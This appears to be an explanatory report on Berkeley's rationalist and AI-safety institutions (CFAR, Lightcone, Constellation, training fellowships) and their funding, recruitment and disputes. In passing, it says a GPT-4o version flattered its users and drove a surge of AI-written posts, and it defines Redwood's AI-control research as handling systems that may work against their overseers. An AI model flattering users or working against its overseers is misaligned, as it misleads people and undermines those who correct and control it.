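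Looking for a crux does not always work. A person may have several modest reasons for an opinion, and would keep it if any one of them proved wrong, so no single crux exists. People also tend to give a respectable reason instead of their real one. Salamon says one good sign from the workshops was that participants often did find the real causes of their choices. CFAR acknowledges that it has not tested most of its material in randomised trials.

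### Recruiting for AI safety

CFAR taught general reasoning, but it says in its fundraising post from the end of 2025 that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because the workshops recruited for MIRI or because they expected CFAR to help with AI risk in some other way. A good share of the paying guests were effective altruists, and Salamon thinks they minded the price less because they saw it as an expense for the cause.

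CFAR's programmes also moved towards AI safety. CFAR ran a three-week summer course for MIRI in 2015. That year the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, recommended a $111,757 grant for a workshop for 45 promising AI students. In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety. Galef stepped down as president at about the same time, and Salamon replaced her. From 2018 CFAR and MIRI jointly ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, holding eight in the first year.

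Salamon has since criticised how she treated the guests. She writes that she was frightened about AI all the time and was most interested in people who might work on AI safety, give money or spread the community's culture. She had little attention left for people with unfamiliar skills. Guests came hoping that CFAR would make them more rational, and some of the staff wanted to do that. The staff suffered too. Many worked more than 60 hours a week, and they sometimes used CFAR's more intrusive techniques to push one another harder.

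Open Philanthropy was CFAR's biggest institutional supporter. According to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, Open Philanthropy had given more than $3.5 million by June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million and Effective Altruism Funds more than $300,000. The six Open Philanthropy grants that Timelines Wiki lists total $3,614,000, a third of which was for summer programmes for mathematically gifted teenagers. Open Philanthropy made a grant of just over $1 million in 2016, but wrote at the time that it had doubts about CFAR's management and had seen only limited improvement in two years. The possible exception was the 2015 course, which it understood to have been fairly successful at finding staff for MIRI.

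### The 2017 impact report

CFAR had tried to measure its effects. In a small randomised trial with about 50 people, those who attended a workshop became less neurotic and more confident that they could reach their goals, judging by surveys of the participants and people close to them. The *New York Times Magazine* writer Jennifer Kahn, who attended a workshop, found the techniques useful for changing her own habits, though she disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy.

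The AI-risk donors were paying for CFAR's effect on the work people did, not for better habits. In January 2017 CFAR published case studies of its influence on MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital, an online discussion platform. In July it counted 909 workshop alumni. For its 2017 impact report, published on 16 December, it asked former participants what they were working on and how far CFAR had contributed to it.

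But participants can't know what careers they would have had without the workshop. Someone who enrolled in 2014 and worked at MIRI in 2017 may have been heading there anyway, and CFAR was looking for such people. Satisfied alumni were also more likely to reply, and the report had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't attended, so it couldn't correct for either problem. CFAR also had an interest in the result, because it published the report on the same day as its appeal for $740,000, which raised $759,829.

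The workshops probably did move some people into AI safety, since MIRI hired from the 2015 course and several organisations could name staff who had come through CFAR. The number of such careers doesn't show whether this helped. Salamon now worries that hard work of this kind can be harmful on average compared with what people would otherwise have done. She also writes of the community's "tendency to enable AI companies", which a retreat full of able programmers could easily have strengthened.

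### The pause and the return

CFAR was short of money before the pandemic. It held no fundraiser in 2018, after criticism of how its alumni council had handled abuse allegations. In spring 2019 it needed a $150,000 grant to avoid major cuts. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it a parting grant of $375,000, enough for about a year. Covid then made residential workshops impossible, and in June CFAR announced a sabbatical.

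Salamon had meanwhile lost faith in how CFAR was recruiting people and getting them to agree with one another. In the autumn of 2022, CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic, which it announced as new and experimental. It then held no standard workshop for three years. Some alumni held gatherings without CFAR. *Blackpool Applied Rationality Unconference 2025* traces a series of small retreats in England to a weekend that former participants held in 2023.

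In the summer of 2025, CFAR tried out classes at a camp. Kingsley (2025) recalls in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* that this made the staff keen to do more. A full workshop followed in California in November and another near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. About two-thirds of the workshop content is old. The rest is meant to stop people from forcing techniques on themselves and borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the architect Christopher Alexander. All the instructors now work very part-time, so that neither their income nor their sense of purpose depends on CFAR. CFAR has begun to call itself "a" Center for Applied Rationality because it no longer wants to be the only one.

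Sabien, who had worked there for three years and written its handbook, advised people not to go. In a comment on CFAR's announcement, he alleged that certain staff had pursued undisclosed agendas and had not reliably put participants' interests first. He thought this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants. He named nobody, described no incident and acknowledged having had no contact with CFAR since 2019. Another commenter replied that neither readers nor CFAR could settle anything without details.

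Salamon's account supports part of the complaint, but she believes CFAR has fixed the problem. Her evidence is that instructors felt relaxed in November, guests found the place friendly, and Questing came top in the exit survey. Sabien had already said he would put little weight on such assurances from the people concerned. One workshop with about 25 guests is also too small to reveal a problem that, on his estimate, affects fewer than one in twenty. In the fundraising post, Salamon disclosed that CFAR might bring Valentine Smith back onto the workshop staff, so that anyone who objected could decide not to give. Seven years earlier, CFAR had announced that he would have no staff or volunteer role.

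At the end of 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, or four months' money, and it published a budget for the coming year:

| Item | Expected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Venue in Bodega Bay, after outside bookings | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Four workshops | about $130,600 |
| Curriculum development | about $25,000 |

That makes roughly $250,000 to $280,000. The venue, a house on the coast north of San Francisco, costs about $285,000 a year to run, and the small net figure depends on $200,000 of bookings from other groups and on what CFAR saves by using the house itself. The workshops also lose money. The November one fell about $28,400 short, although CFAR says 25 guests paying full price would cover its costs.

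CFAR asked for $125,000 and hoped for $200,000. It no longer promised donors any benefit for AI safety, and Salamon wrote that she would rather close CFAR than return to that promise. CFAR later reported on its fundraising page that it had fallen short of its goal and had spent all the donations on staff preparing workshops. Gifts of $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor had kept it running through much of 2025. If it has to, CFAR can sell the Bodega Bay house and operate on the proceeds for a few years. It had planned about four workshops for 2026, but after January the next one it scheduled was for 30 September to 4 October (CFAR (2026)).

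## Lightcone Infrastructure: a forum and a conference campus

Lightcone began as a team inside CFAR and kept taking on new work while CFAR shrank. It is now a separate charity run by Oliver Habryka. Its best-known projects are LessWrong and the Lighthaven campus. It also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a yearly conference and a writing residency, and builds websites for other groups. Customers pay most of the campus's costs. Nearly everything else depends on donations, and in December 2025 Habryka warned that Lightcone would probably shut down if it could not raise $1.4 million.

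### Running LessWrong

Yudkowsky and his colleagues stopped maintaining LessWrong around 2012, and by 2016 activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Habryka blamed old software and a lack of moderators. In a funding application on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, he recalls deciding in 2017 to rewrite the software from scratch. The new version opened late that year. In 2018 his team added the AI Alignment Forum, a part of LessWrong for research on alignment and existential risk from AI.

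The Alignment Forum was meant to make the field easier to enter. Habryka estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand it from public material, because researchers explained much of their work only in conversation. He thinks 20 to 30 hours with the best posts was enough by 2020. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

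Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Users with more karma of their own have stronger votes. To order posts, LessWrong uses the same basic method as Hacker News, a popular site for programmers, and weighs votes against age. In the best-known version of the Hacker News formula, a post with P points after T hours gets the score

(P − 1) / (T + 2)^1.8.

A post with 51 points after 22 hours scores 0.16, while one with 11 points after four hours scores 0.40 and appears above it. LessWrong sets its own numbers, but a post there also drops down the page unless it gets votes soon after publication. In 2025 Lightcone added a feed of old and new posts intended to match what each reader wants. Habryka finds it "kind of janky" and thinks it shows him too many old posts.

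Much of the moderators' work is now rejecting text written by language models. In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that new content had more than tripled and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI writing. Rejections jumped in March 2025, which Habryka blames on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users. He doesn't explain the link, but a chatbot's praise would give users a reason to publish their theories.

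Chatbots also send hundreds or thousands of people a day to LessWrong as a good place to discuss AI. Some of them may become valuable contributors, so the moderators can't turn all newcomers away. They use automatic detectors to find likely AI text. A new screen for sorting submissions, modelled on an email program, cut processing time by about 40%. If that means 40% less time per submission, three times as many submissions would still take 80% more time than before. Anyone can read the rejected posts on a public page.

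Some readers object to the forum's design. In the appeal, Habryka quotes one who wants to abolish weighted votes and authors' power to moderate comments on their own posts, because he thinks both encourage groupthink. He would accept harsh or ignorant comments, even if they discouraged some people from posting.

### Lighthaven, LessOnline and Inkhaven

Lighthaven grew out of a shared office that Lightcone opened in 2021 for people working on existential risk. When Lightcone ran programmes for newcomers there, established researchers felt overwhelmed, and some of the newcomers treated them with unhealthy awe. Habryka wanted a place where the two groups could meet without constantly getting in each other's way. Lightcone renovated the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel with separate buildings around a shared courtyard, into a seven-building campus of about 30,000 square feet.

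Outside organisations run almost all the events. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* gave a rough price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower rates for projects the team considers good for the world. The biggest customer in 2025 was MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, which booked the campus for five months and paid about $1.2 million, over a third of Lighthaven's revenue. MATS was about to move to its own premises. Almost every other customer pays more per day, so Habryka expects the departure to raise revenue in the long run. For 2026 he forecast a rise of only $100,000 to $200,000, because he doubted that Lightcone could complete the transition within the year.

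The campus is also a social centre. Alexander held an Astral Codex Ten meetup there on 10 June 2026, the week of Manifest, a prediction-market conference. He wrote in *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday* that the Berkeley gathering is usually the blog's biggest. Transformer's reporter called Lighthaven the rationalists' default "clubhouse" and noted that women are usually scarce there.

Lightcone organised two events of its own in 2025, including LessOnline, a yearly conference for bloggers and their readers. LessOnline drew more than 600 people, and the 360 who filled in the feedback form rated it 8.5 out of 10 on average. It barely broke even in its first year, 2024, but made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025.

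The other, Inkhaven, brought 41 writers to Lighthaven in November to publish a post every day. They paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, though about half needed financial help, and sponsors gave around $75,000. Habryka estimates that Lightcone still lost about $50,000, mainly because it could have rented the campus to someone else.

Residents wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for other posts, and took 11 of the top 20 places. Habryka concluded that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as other posts to reach the top 20, but by his figures it was three times as likely (5.2% against 1.7%). He treats the karma as evidence of quality, but it is fairly weak evidence because 41 people who spend a month reading one another's work may also vote for it.

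Alexander mentored at a later session, due to end on 11 December 2026. He said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* that he felt bad making his mentees write at least 500 words a day without doing it himself, and that he would try to keep up with them for the second half.

### Websites for other people

Lightcone's most widely seen work in 2025 was the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how companies might build a superintelligence within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the story in April with Alexander's help. By December the site had received about ten million page views, and Habryka guesses that around 100 million people had read or watched something about it. Lightcone charged about $100,000 for the site, which didn't cover the salaries of the staff who worked on it.

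Habryka thinks Lightcone deserves about 30% of the credit for the story's impact, while the AI Futures team estimates closer to 15%. He thinks the story's timelines are too short and the version with a happy ending is extremely unrealistic, but he believes the story probably helped the world by making people take the subject seriously.

His team also built the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and tried and failed to get the publisher to change a cover that Habryka considered horrible. He claims about 7% of the credit for the book. In October the team had a week to build a site for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging Democrats to moderate their positions and pay more attention to voters. The staff worked through about three nights. Because a charity may not support candidates, Lightcone charged the market rate and stayed out of the content. The report's team asked Habryka to print a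 disclaimer that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing its philosophical views.

### Who paid in 2025

Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million of mortgage interest. Customers paid about $3.2 million, so donors had to supply the remaining $400,000. LessWrong and the other projects used another $1.7 million of donations. Lightcone also owed a second $1 million of interest, which it had put off when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX disrupted its funding. (In the appeal Habryka describes this once as the payment for 2024 and once as the payment for 2023.)

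| | Spending | Customers paid | Donors paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven, with one year's interest | $3.6M | $3.2M | $0.4M |
| Deferred interest on Lighthaven | $1.0M | $0 | $1.0M |
| LessWrong and other projects, net of income | $1.7M | – | $1.7M |
| Total | $6.3M | $3.2M | $3.1M |

Customers therefore paid about half of the total. Without a mortgage, Lighthaven would have made a surplus of $600,000. With both interest payments, it needed $1.4 million from donors, nearly as much as all of Lightcone's other work did. Lightcone may recover some of this, because about $300,000 of the campus's costs was property tax, and it has applied for an exemption.

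Salaries are the largest expense. Habryka's policy is to pay people about 70% of what they could earn in industry, though he says pay has drifted below that. After the previous year's appeal, one reader calculated that six staff members earned about $230,000 each and suggested halving their pay while the charity was struggling to survive. He also thought Lightcone should charge its regular customers nearly the most they would pay, since they would lose the venue if Lightcone went bankrupt.

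### The December appeal

Lightcone expected to need about $2 million in donations in 2026, when it had only one interest payment due, and Habryka hoped to raise $3 million. It had less than a month's money in the bank when he published the appeal on 13 December 2025. With $2 million, Lightcone could carry on as before and add a project and one or two employees. With $1.4 million, it would survive by mortgaging a property it owns next door, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest. If it raised less than that, he expected to close Lightcone, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere to keep LessWrong's old posts.

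Lightcone needed individual donors because Coefficient Giving, its largest institutional funder, had stopped supporting it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million in donations. It would have offered 25% if Lightcone had not been repaying help with a settlement over FTX money. Alexander endorsed the appeal on Astral Codex Ten. Donors could get a T-shirt for giving more than $1,000, a plaque for more than $2,000, and a room or gazebo with their name on it for more than $20,000.

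On 7 June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed a total of $1,457,155, which was $57,000 above the closing point and about $543,000 short of the goal. The actual total may be higher, because donors could also give by other routes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's contribution would add about $182,000 if the figure leaves it out. Lightcone still listed the same fundraiser as its official one on 25 August 2026, so any new appeal opened after that.

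Lightcone stayed open and has found another possible source of income in Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors can read grant applications, follow the advice of evaluators, and split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. The first round of grants had been decided by 14 November 2026. Donors pay fees of 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators. To cover $2 million a year from its share, Lightcone would need about $67 million in grants to pass through the platform annually, even if the platform cost nothing to run. Lightcone's earlier grantmaking software took several years to distribute just over $100 million.

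### What a donation buys

Habryka also tried to put a value on the work, though he warned that his estimates would miss nearly all of its complexity. Several depend on advertising prices. He calculates that buying the ten million page views that *AI 2027* received would have cost $20 million at $2 a click. But showing adverts to the same readers, at $2 per thousand views, would have earned $20,000. The project cost about $750,000, so whether it looks worth the money depends on which price one uses.

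The higher figure is too high even by its own method, because it applies the price of a click to every page view. Paying for a click brings in one visitor, who may then open several pages, and the ten million views came from about five million people. Counting visitors instead of views halves the value to $10 million. Neither price measures whether anyone understood the story or acted on it.

Estimates of LessWrong's value vary just as widely. Habryka estimates that adverts on the site would earn about $40,000 a year, far less than the $1 million or more it costs to run, and that buying its readers' attention would cost between $4 million and $40 million. In 2025 he suggested multiplying these figures, which came from the previous year's appeal, by about 1.5 to reflect growth. His totals show users rising 40%, from about 3 million to 4.2 million, but page views rising only 10%, from 20 million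 to 22 million. That is hard to reconcile with the 65% rise in sessions and views he reports elsewhere. He also thinks visits by AI agents have made the growth look about twice as large as it was.

For Lighthaven he used customers' own valuations. Lightcone asked some regular customers for the most they would pay, estimated what hosting them would cost, and charged the midpoint. On average, customers valued an event at twice its cost, so an event that cost $100 to host was worth $200 to the customer, who paid $150, or three-quarters of its value. At that ratio, revenue of $3.1 million implies about $4.1 million of value, more than the campus cost in 2025. These valuations are better evidence than web traffic because customers were naming prices they might have to pay, which gave them a reason to name low ones. But they measure what the campus is worth to its customers, so a donor still has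 to decide whether those customers' work is worth supporting.

The evidence most relevant to AI safety comes from a 2023 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people doing promising work what had influenced them. LessWrong (apart from Yudkowsky's writing) and Lightcone's other projects received about 55 mentions. Habryka divided this by their budget, a calculation he calls an abuse of numbers, and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars, slightly ahead of the careers charity 80,000 Hours on 6.4. However, Open Philanthropy had rounded its counts to the nearest five, and if the real number was 50, Lightcone falls behind with 6.2.

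Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, thinks LessWrong has been strongly positive for AI safety. But he points out that the survey went to people the community had helped, so it was poorly suited to finding harm. It also measured the value of the whole site, while a donor needs to know what another dollar adds. Users write most of LessWrong's content for free, so he suspects that the benefit of each extra dollar falls faster there than at many other charities his team funds.

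None of these calculations shows that the influence was good. One donor, who gave $10,000 with his wife, worried that politicians might take the danger of AI less seriously because they associated it with "nerdy weirdos like many of us here", and that this could outweigh everything Lightcone had achieved. The reader who opposed weighted voting would have given only to Lighthaven. He thought the forum was drawing writers away from independent blogs, where they would be more visible.

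Zvi Mowshowitz named Lightcone his first choice among the charities he reviewed. He disclosed that he sits on CFAR's board and has long-standing relationships with everyone involved.

### Whom Lighthaven should host

Mikhail Samin (2025), a former donor, objected in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* to the people Lightcone was willing to do business with. He said he published the post on 2 November, at the start of his residency at Inkhaven, because he didn't want to use skills he learned there against the organisers.

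Samin's first complaint was that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman spoke. When Samin asked about this, Habryka said Lightcone would also rent the campus to AI companies that wanted to recruit people to make their systems more capable, perhaps at a higher price. Samin thought this betrayed donors who had paid to keep the campus open because they believed it served humanity's long-term future, and he knew two donors who regretted their gifts.

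Habryka confirmed the policy in his comments on the post, now titled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. He said the extra charge might raise the price to three or four times the usual cost or more, and that at a high enough price the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. When another reader pointed out that a company that accepted the price would presumably expect to benefit, Habryka agreed that his policy allowed for this.

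That weakens his first answer, since companies will mostly turn down deals that are bad for them. The remaining argument is that Lightcone could do more good with the money than the event would do harm. Donors have little reason to object if they accept such trades, but a good reason to give elsewhere if they think nobody should help these companies at any price.

Samin also alleged that Habryka could not be trusted with sensitive information. He had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping Habryka and the group would cooperate, and afterwards asked him not to use the information for anything else. A week later Habryka replied, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". Habryka says the request went far beyond secrecy, because it would have stopped him from considering the information in his own plans if that might hurt the group. He says he would have refused if Samin had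 asked before telling him. He also says he treated the information as sensitive. Samin says Habryka had already told some people, but does not know of him ever using it against the group.

During the argument, Habryka described a deal he might have accepted, in which Samin acknowledged the burden on him and owed him a small favour. Samin replied that this would have worked. The quarrel seems to have been mostly about whether a person can tell someone something and impose conditions afterwards. Samin's claim that Habryka puts personal conflicts above shared goals goes well beyond that evidence.

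A friend of Samin's feared that Habryka could read private messages on LessWrong. Habryka answered that staff look at them only when someone in the conversation reports spam. He added that message text sometimes appears in error logs and that Lightcone has no special safeguard against that.

The two men also disagreed about whether LessWrong needs so much money. Habryka put the cost of a skeleton staff at $300,000 or more a year. In his earlier Manifund application, he had budgeted $1.3 million for LessWrong's core staff and only $100,000 for hosting and software. Samin is therefore right that Lightcone could keep the site online for much less, though it would have far fewer people to develop and moderate it. Habryka replied that LessWrong accounts for most of Lightcone's spending, but this is true only after subtracting what customers pay for Lighthaven.

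Samin later wrote that Lightcone had banned him from Lighthaven and put him on a list it shares with event organisers. LessWrong readers had voted his post down to −60. Six weeks later, they gave Habryka's appeal more than 300 points. Habryka had included Samin's advice not to donate among the appeal's endorsements.

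## Constellation and the training programmes: research offices and recruitment

Constellation is a shared research office where many of Berkeley's AI-safety researchers work day to day, while Lighthaven is busiest during conferences and courses. The nonprofit that runs Constellation also supports several of the fellowships that bring new people into the field.

Redwood Research, an AI-safety charity founded in 2021, started Constellation and at first ran it alongside its own research. By July 2022 Redwood had about 30 people there. Staff from MIRI, Lightcone, the forecasting group AI Impacts and several other organisations also had desks, as did staff of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. Two of the field's main funders therefore shared an office with groups that depended on their grants. Grantmakers who work alongside the people they fund learn a lot about who does good work, but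 may also find it harder to turn them down.

Constellation later became a separate nonprofit. It now calls itself the Constellation Institute, though Idealist's *Constellation Research Center* uses an earlier name. Constellation says in The Impact Job's *Constellation Institute* that more than 200 people use its workspace each week. Its website lists 33 staff, including an interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, and an executive chef. Built In LA's *Constellation Institute* gives 49 employees, probably because one of the sources is out of date or counts people differently.

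The same staff page does not list a budget or any donors. Open Philanthropy recommended about $20 million in grants to Redwood in 2021 and 2022, but that money also paid for Redwood's research, so the total is a poor guide to what the office cost.

### Getting a desk

In 2022 Constellation had no application form and mostly admitted staff of organisations already in the building, though members could bring guests. Lightcone's office nearby was easier for independent researchers to join. About 140 people had access to it, and about 40 came in a typical week. Both offices were selective, and people who were turned down might never learn why.

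Lightcone closed its office in 2023. Constellation has since added a visiting fellows programme, and people can email to request a short visit. FAR.AI, a research charity, runs another shared office in Berkeley called FAR Labs, which takes applications from short-term visitors and long-term members.

This arrangement makes sense for an office whose members discuss unpublished research. It also favours people who already know a member, as the group houses do when they fill a room by asking around.

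### The organisations around it

Redwood studies AI control, or ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to work against the people in charge of it. METR tests how much AI systems can do without human help and whether that could make them dangerous. FAR.AI runs its office, looks for weaknesses in AI systems and organises events for researchers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, studies machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to learn from them.

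People move between these groups and the programmes that train their staff. Ross worked at GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Henry Sleight was a fellow at Constellation under Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. Sleight then built up the London branch of MATS, the training programme that was Lighthaven's biggest customer, and now works on special projects at Constellation. Aris Richardson, a research manager at Constellation, has worked for MATS and for Berkeley's student AI-safety group.

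### A headquarters or an office

Constellation says it wants to reduce the risk of human extinction, permanent loss of control to AI, and lasting authoritarian rule. It lists four ways to do this: placing talented people in important jobs, helping founders start organisations, helping existing ones grow, and getting people to cooperate. Constellation's *Network & Research* advertises a weekly seminar and describes a November 2025 workshop for people working in industry. Another programme brings senior decision-makers to Berkeley to learn about AI risks.

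The *Wall Street Journal* reported on Constellation in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put AI risk on the front pages. Xataka, a Spanish technology site that summarised the report, calls the office the headquarters where the people who talk most about an AI apocalypse coordinate. The site says these people have influenced Anthropic's internal culture and the debate about regulation.

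Much of Xataka's evidence is biographical. It reports that many of Anthropic's founders and early employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, came out of effective altruism and the rationalist community, though the Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, used to work at MIRI. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at 10%. These connections are good evidence that the same circles produced the warnings and some of the companies, but much weaker evidence about what happens at Constellation, since a person can move from MIRI to Anthropic without ever having worked at Constellation.

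Wang (2026) makes a stronger accusation about the wider network in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded. Wang alleges that effective altruists in Silicon Valley planned to win public support for a government-imposed AI slowdown by working through political committees, philanthropies, research charities and advocacy groups.

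Constellation says that it helps people coordinate, so the dispute is about what they coordinate on. A shared office helps people plan experiments as much as campaigns. Messages assigning people public roles, or grants that required recipients to call for a slowdown, would be much better evidence for Wang's accusation than the fact that people know each other.

### From a first course to a job

A newcomer often starts with an online course. BlueDot Impact, a charity based in London, runs some of the best known, in which small groups read about AI safety and discuss it with a facilitator. University groups offer similar courses, and some people read LessWrong for a year instead. Newcomers can do any of these without moving to Berkeley or giving up a job.

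Someone who wants to do technical research then has to learn to run experiments on AI models. ARENA, a course of about a month in London, teaches this to people who can already program. It grew out of teaching material that Redwood wrote for its bootcamps in Berkeley. Other beginners join SPAR, which pairs them with a mentor for a part-time project they can do from home. At this stage, people aim to have a piece of work to show, because the next programmes choose among many applicants who have read the same material.

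The next step is usually a full-time fellowship such as MATS, which began in late 2021 as a project of a Stanford student initiative on existential risk. Applicants choose the mentors they want to work with, many of whom set their own tests or questions, and the mentors pick from the people who do well. Each fellow then spends about three months on a research project, meeting the mentor regularly and getting help from a research manager. Many stay longer to finish their work. In recent rounds MATS has accepted well under a tenth of its applicants.

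Constellation runs its own fellowship, Astra, and Constellation says the same team supports fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI. The terms that three of the programmes advertised for fellows starting around the beginning of 2026 differed a good deal:

| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $1,250 |
| Astra | up to 6 months | $8,400 a month | about $1,940 |
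| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | $3,850 |

MATS also provides housing. A single room near the offices already cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month in 2022, or about $400 a week. Including that amount brings MATS within about $300 a week of Astra, but Anthropic still pays more than twice as much as MATS. Anthropic's rate would come to about $200,000 over a full year.

Matthew Khoriaty, from the San Francisco picnic, turned down an Amazon job paying roughly that much for his fellowship at Pivotal, another AI-safety charity, according to Marketplace. Skye Gunasekaran, who was also at the picnic, was reconsidering her plans for a doctorate. Someone in either position who chose Anthropic's fellowship instead could work on safety without sacrificing much, at least until the fellowship ended.

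After a fellowship, some people look for jobs at a charity such as Redwood or METR, at an AI company or in government. Others start an organisation, go back to university or apply for a grant to continue on their own. A fellowship gives them a paper and a reference from someone employers know. It doesn't guarantee a job, and four months is a short time to finish a research project and find work.

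### Where the fellows go

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 of them replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on making AI more capable.

The 78% retention rate is impressive, but fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey, and those who had left AI safety had less reason to. The survey also grouped people by type of work, so a graduate doing alignment research at Anthropic would count the same as one doing it at a charity. The results don't show what share had joined AI companies.

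Anthropic said that more than 40% of the first group of fellows in its own programme later joined the company full-time. Constellation reported that over 80% of Astra's first group were working full-time in AI safety, at employers including charities, AI companies and government bodies. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the Astra figure would include anyone who took a safety job at Anthropic.

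All three figures come from organisations that use them to attract applicants, and two of the figures describe a single early group. These fellowships have since grown, so more recent graduates may have had a harder time finding work.

### What the funder's surveys could measure

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023 to find out what had brought them into this work. It invited people whom it or its advisers thought were doing valuable work on existential risks, or were likely to. In both surveys, respondents often named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, university groups and personal contacts. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects received about 55 mentions in 2023, or roughly one respondent in six if each mention came from a different person.

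These answers help show how successful people found the field, including what share of them took a course. But a funder deciding whether to pay for a course needs to know how likely it is to help the next person who takes it, which the survey doesn't estimate.

Suppose 60 survey respondents credit a particular course. That is an excellent record if 100 people took the course, but if 6,000 did, only 1% of them credit it in the survey, and some of those would have entered the field anyway. The survey results would include the same 60 mentions in either case, because they leave out the other 40 or 5,940 people who took the course.

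Those are also the people most likely to have lost something. Some may have left good jobs and spent two years applying for fellowships, and others may have burned out. If 1,000 people each spend 20 hours applying for a fellowship that takes 50 of them, the 950 who are rejected have spent a total of 19,000 hours, more than nine years of full-time work. Some will have learned something from applying, but a survey of people already judged successful can't show how many.

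The survey also can't be used to detect harm done by the successful people themselves. A researcher whose work turns out to speed up dangerous AI would still count as a success if the people choosing the sample had thought well of her. They also had an interest in the results, because Open Philanthropy had funded many of the programmes that respondents were asked about. Surveying more people of the same kind would make the counts more precise but wouldn't fix these problems.

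A better test would start with everyone who applied to a programme. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should be fairly similar. A few years later, they could ask both groups what they were doing and whether they were glad they had applied. This wouldn't settle whether the resulting work was good, but it would come much closer to measuring what the programme had changed.

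### Recruiting for the companies

The most serious complaint about this route is that it supplies staff to the companies whose products its organisers fear. Anna Salamon's worry that the community tends to "enable AI companies" applies at least as well to the fellowships as to CFAR's workshops. Constellation warns of human extinction and also helps to run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic hires two-fifths of a group of fellows, the programme is partly a long job interview, and lower-paying charities have to compete with Anthropic for the same people.

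More experienced people take the same step. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team investigating how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says he was moving to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how it should behave. A funder and a company can therefore recruit from the same small group of people who have thought about these risks for years.

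The usual reply is that safety research is most useful where people build the systems. Company researchers can study models before release and may be able to delay one that looks dangerous. The companies will fill these jobs anyway, so it is better if the people they hire care about the risk. The MATS survey gives this reply some support, since only one respondent reported working on capabilities.

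An AI company may benefit from safety research in ways the researchers dislike. Work that makes a model more obedient can make it easier to sell, and a respected safety team can help the company recruit engineers for its other work. A participant's job may also change after the training programme stops tracking it. There is a larger dispute over whether anyone should work for such a company at all.

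In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a critical history of the community, the software engineer Duncan (2026) also asks who checks the people who now want the public to trust them on AI. The fellowships make that question harder to answer. Someone who evaluates Anthropic's models for a charity may have trained with the company's researchers, may share an office with some of its former fellows, and may hope to work there next. Knowing the company well can make her a better evaluator, but these ties also give her a reason to avoid offending it.

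Coxon's career shows that worry about AI doesn't always lead to safety work. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a large model most of its abilities. Yet his farewell note, which Duncan quotes, warned that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. To show how often the fellowships lead to jobs like his, the programmes would need to publish where each group's members work and what kind of work they do, then ask again after a few years.

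## Breakaway groups and misconduct

Workshops and fellowships bring newcomers to Berkeley, where their colleagues, housemates and friends are often the same few people. Most come to no harm, but former members of Leverage Research say that its psychological experiments damaged them. Prosecutors have charged members of a group known as the Zizians with murder, and since 2023 women have publicly described sexual misconduct in the wider community.

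### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded Leverage Research in 2011 and later settled it in Oakland. He wanted to help a small number of people improve the world enormously, and thought they would first have to understand the mind. He believed that if Leverage could find out what stops people from thinking and working well, it could train its members to solve problems that had defeated everyone else. The organisation and the companies around it grew to a few dozen people. In its early years, Leverage also ran summits for effective altruists.

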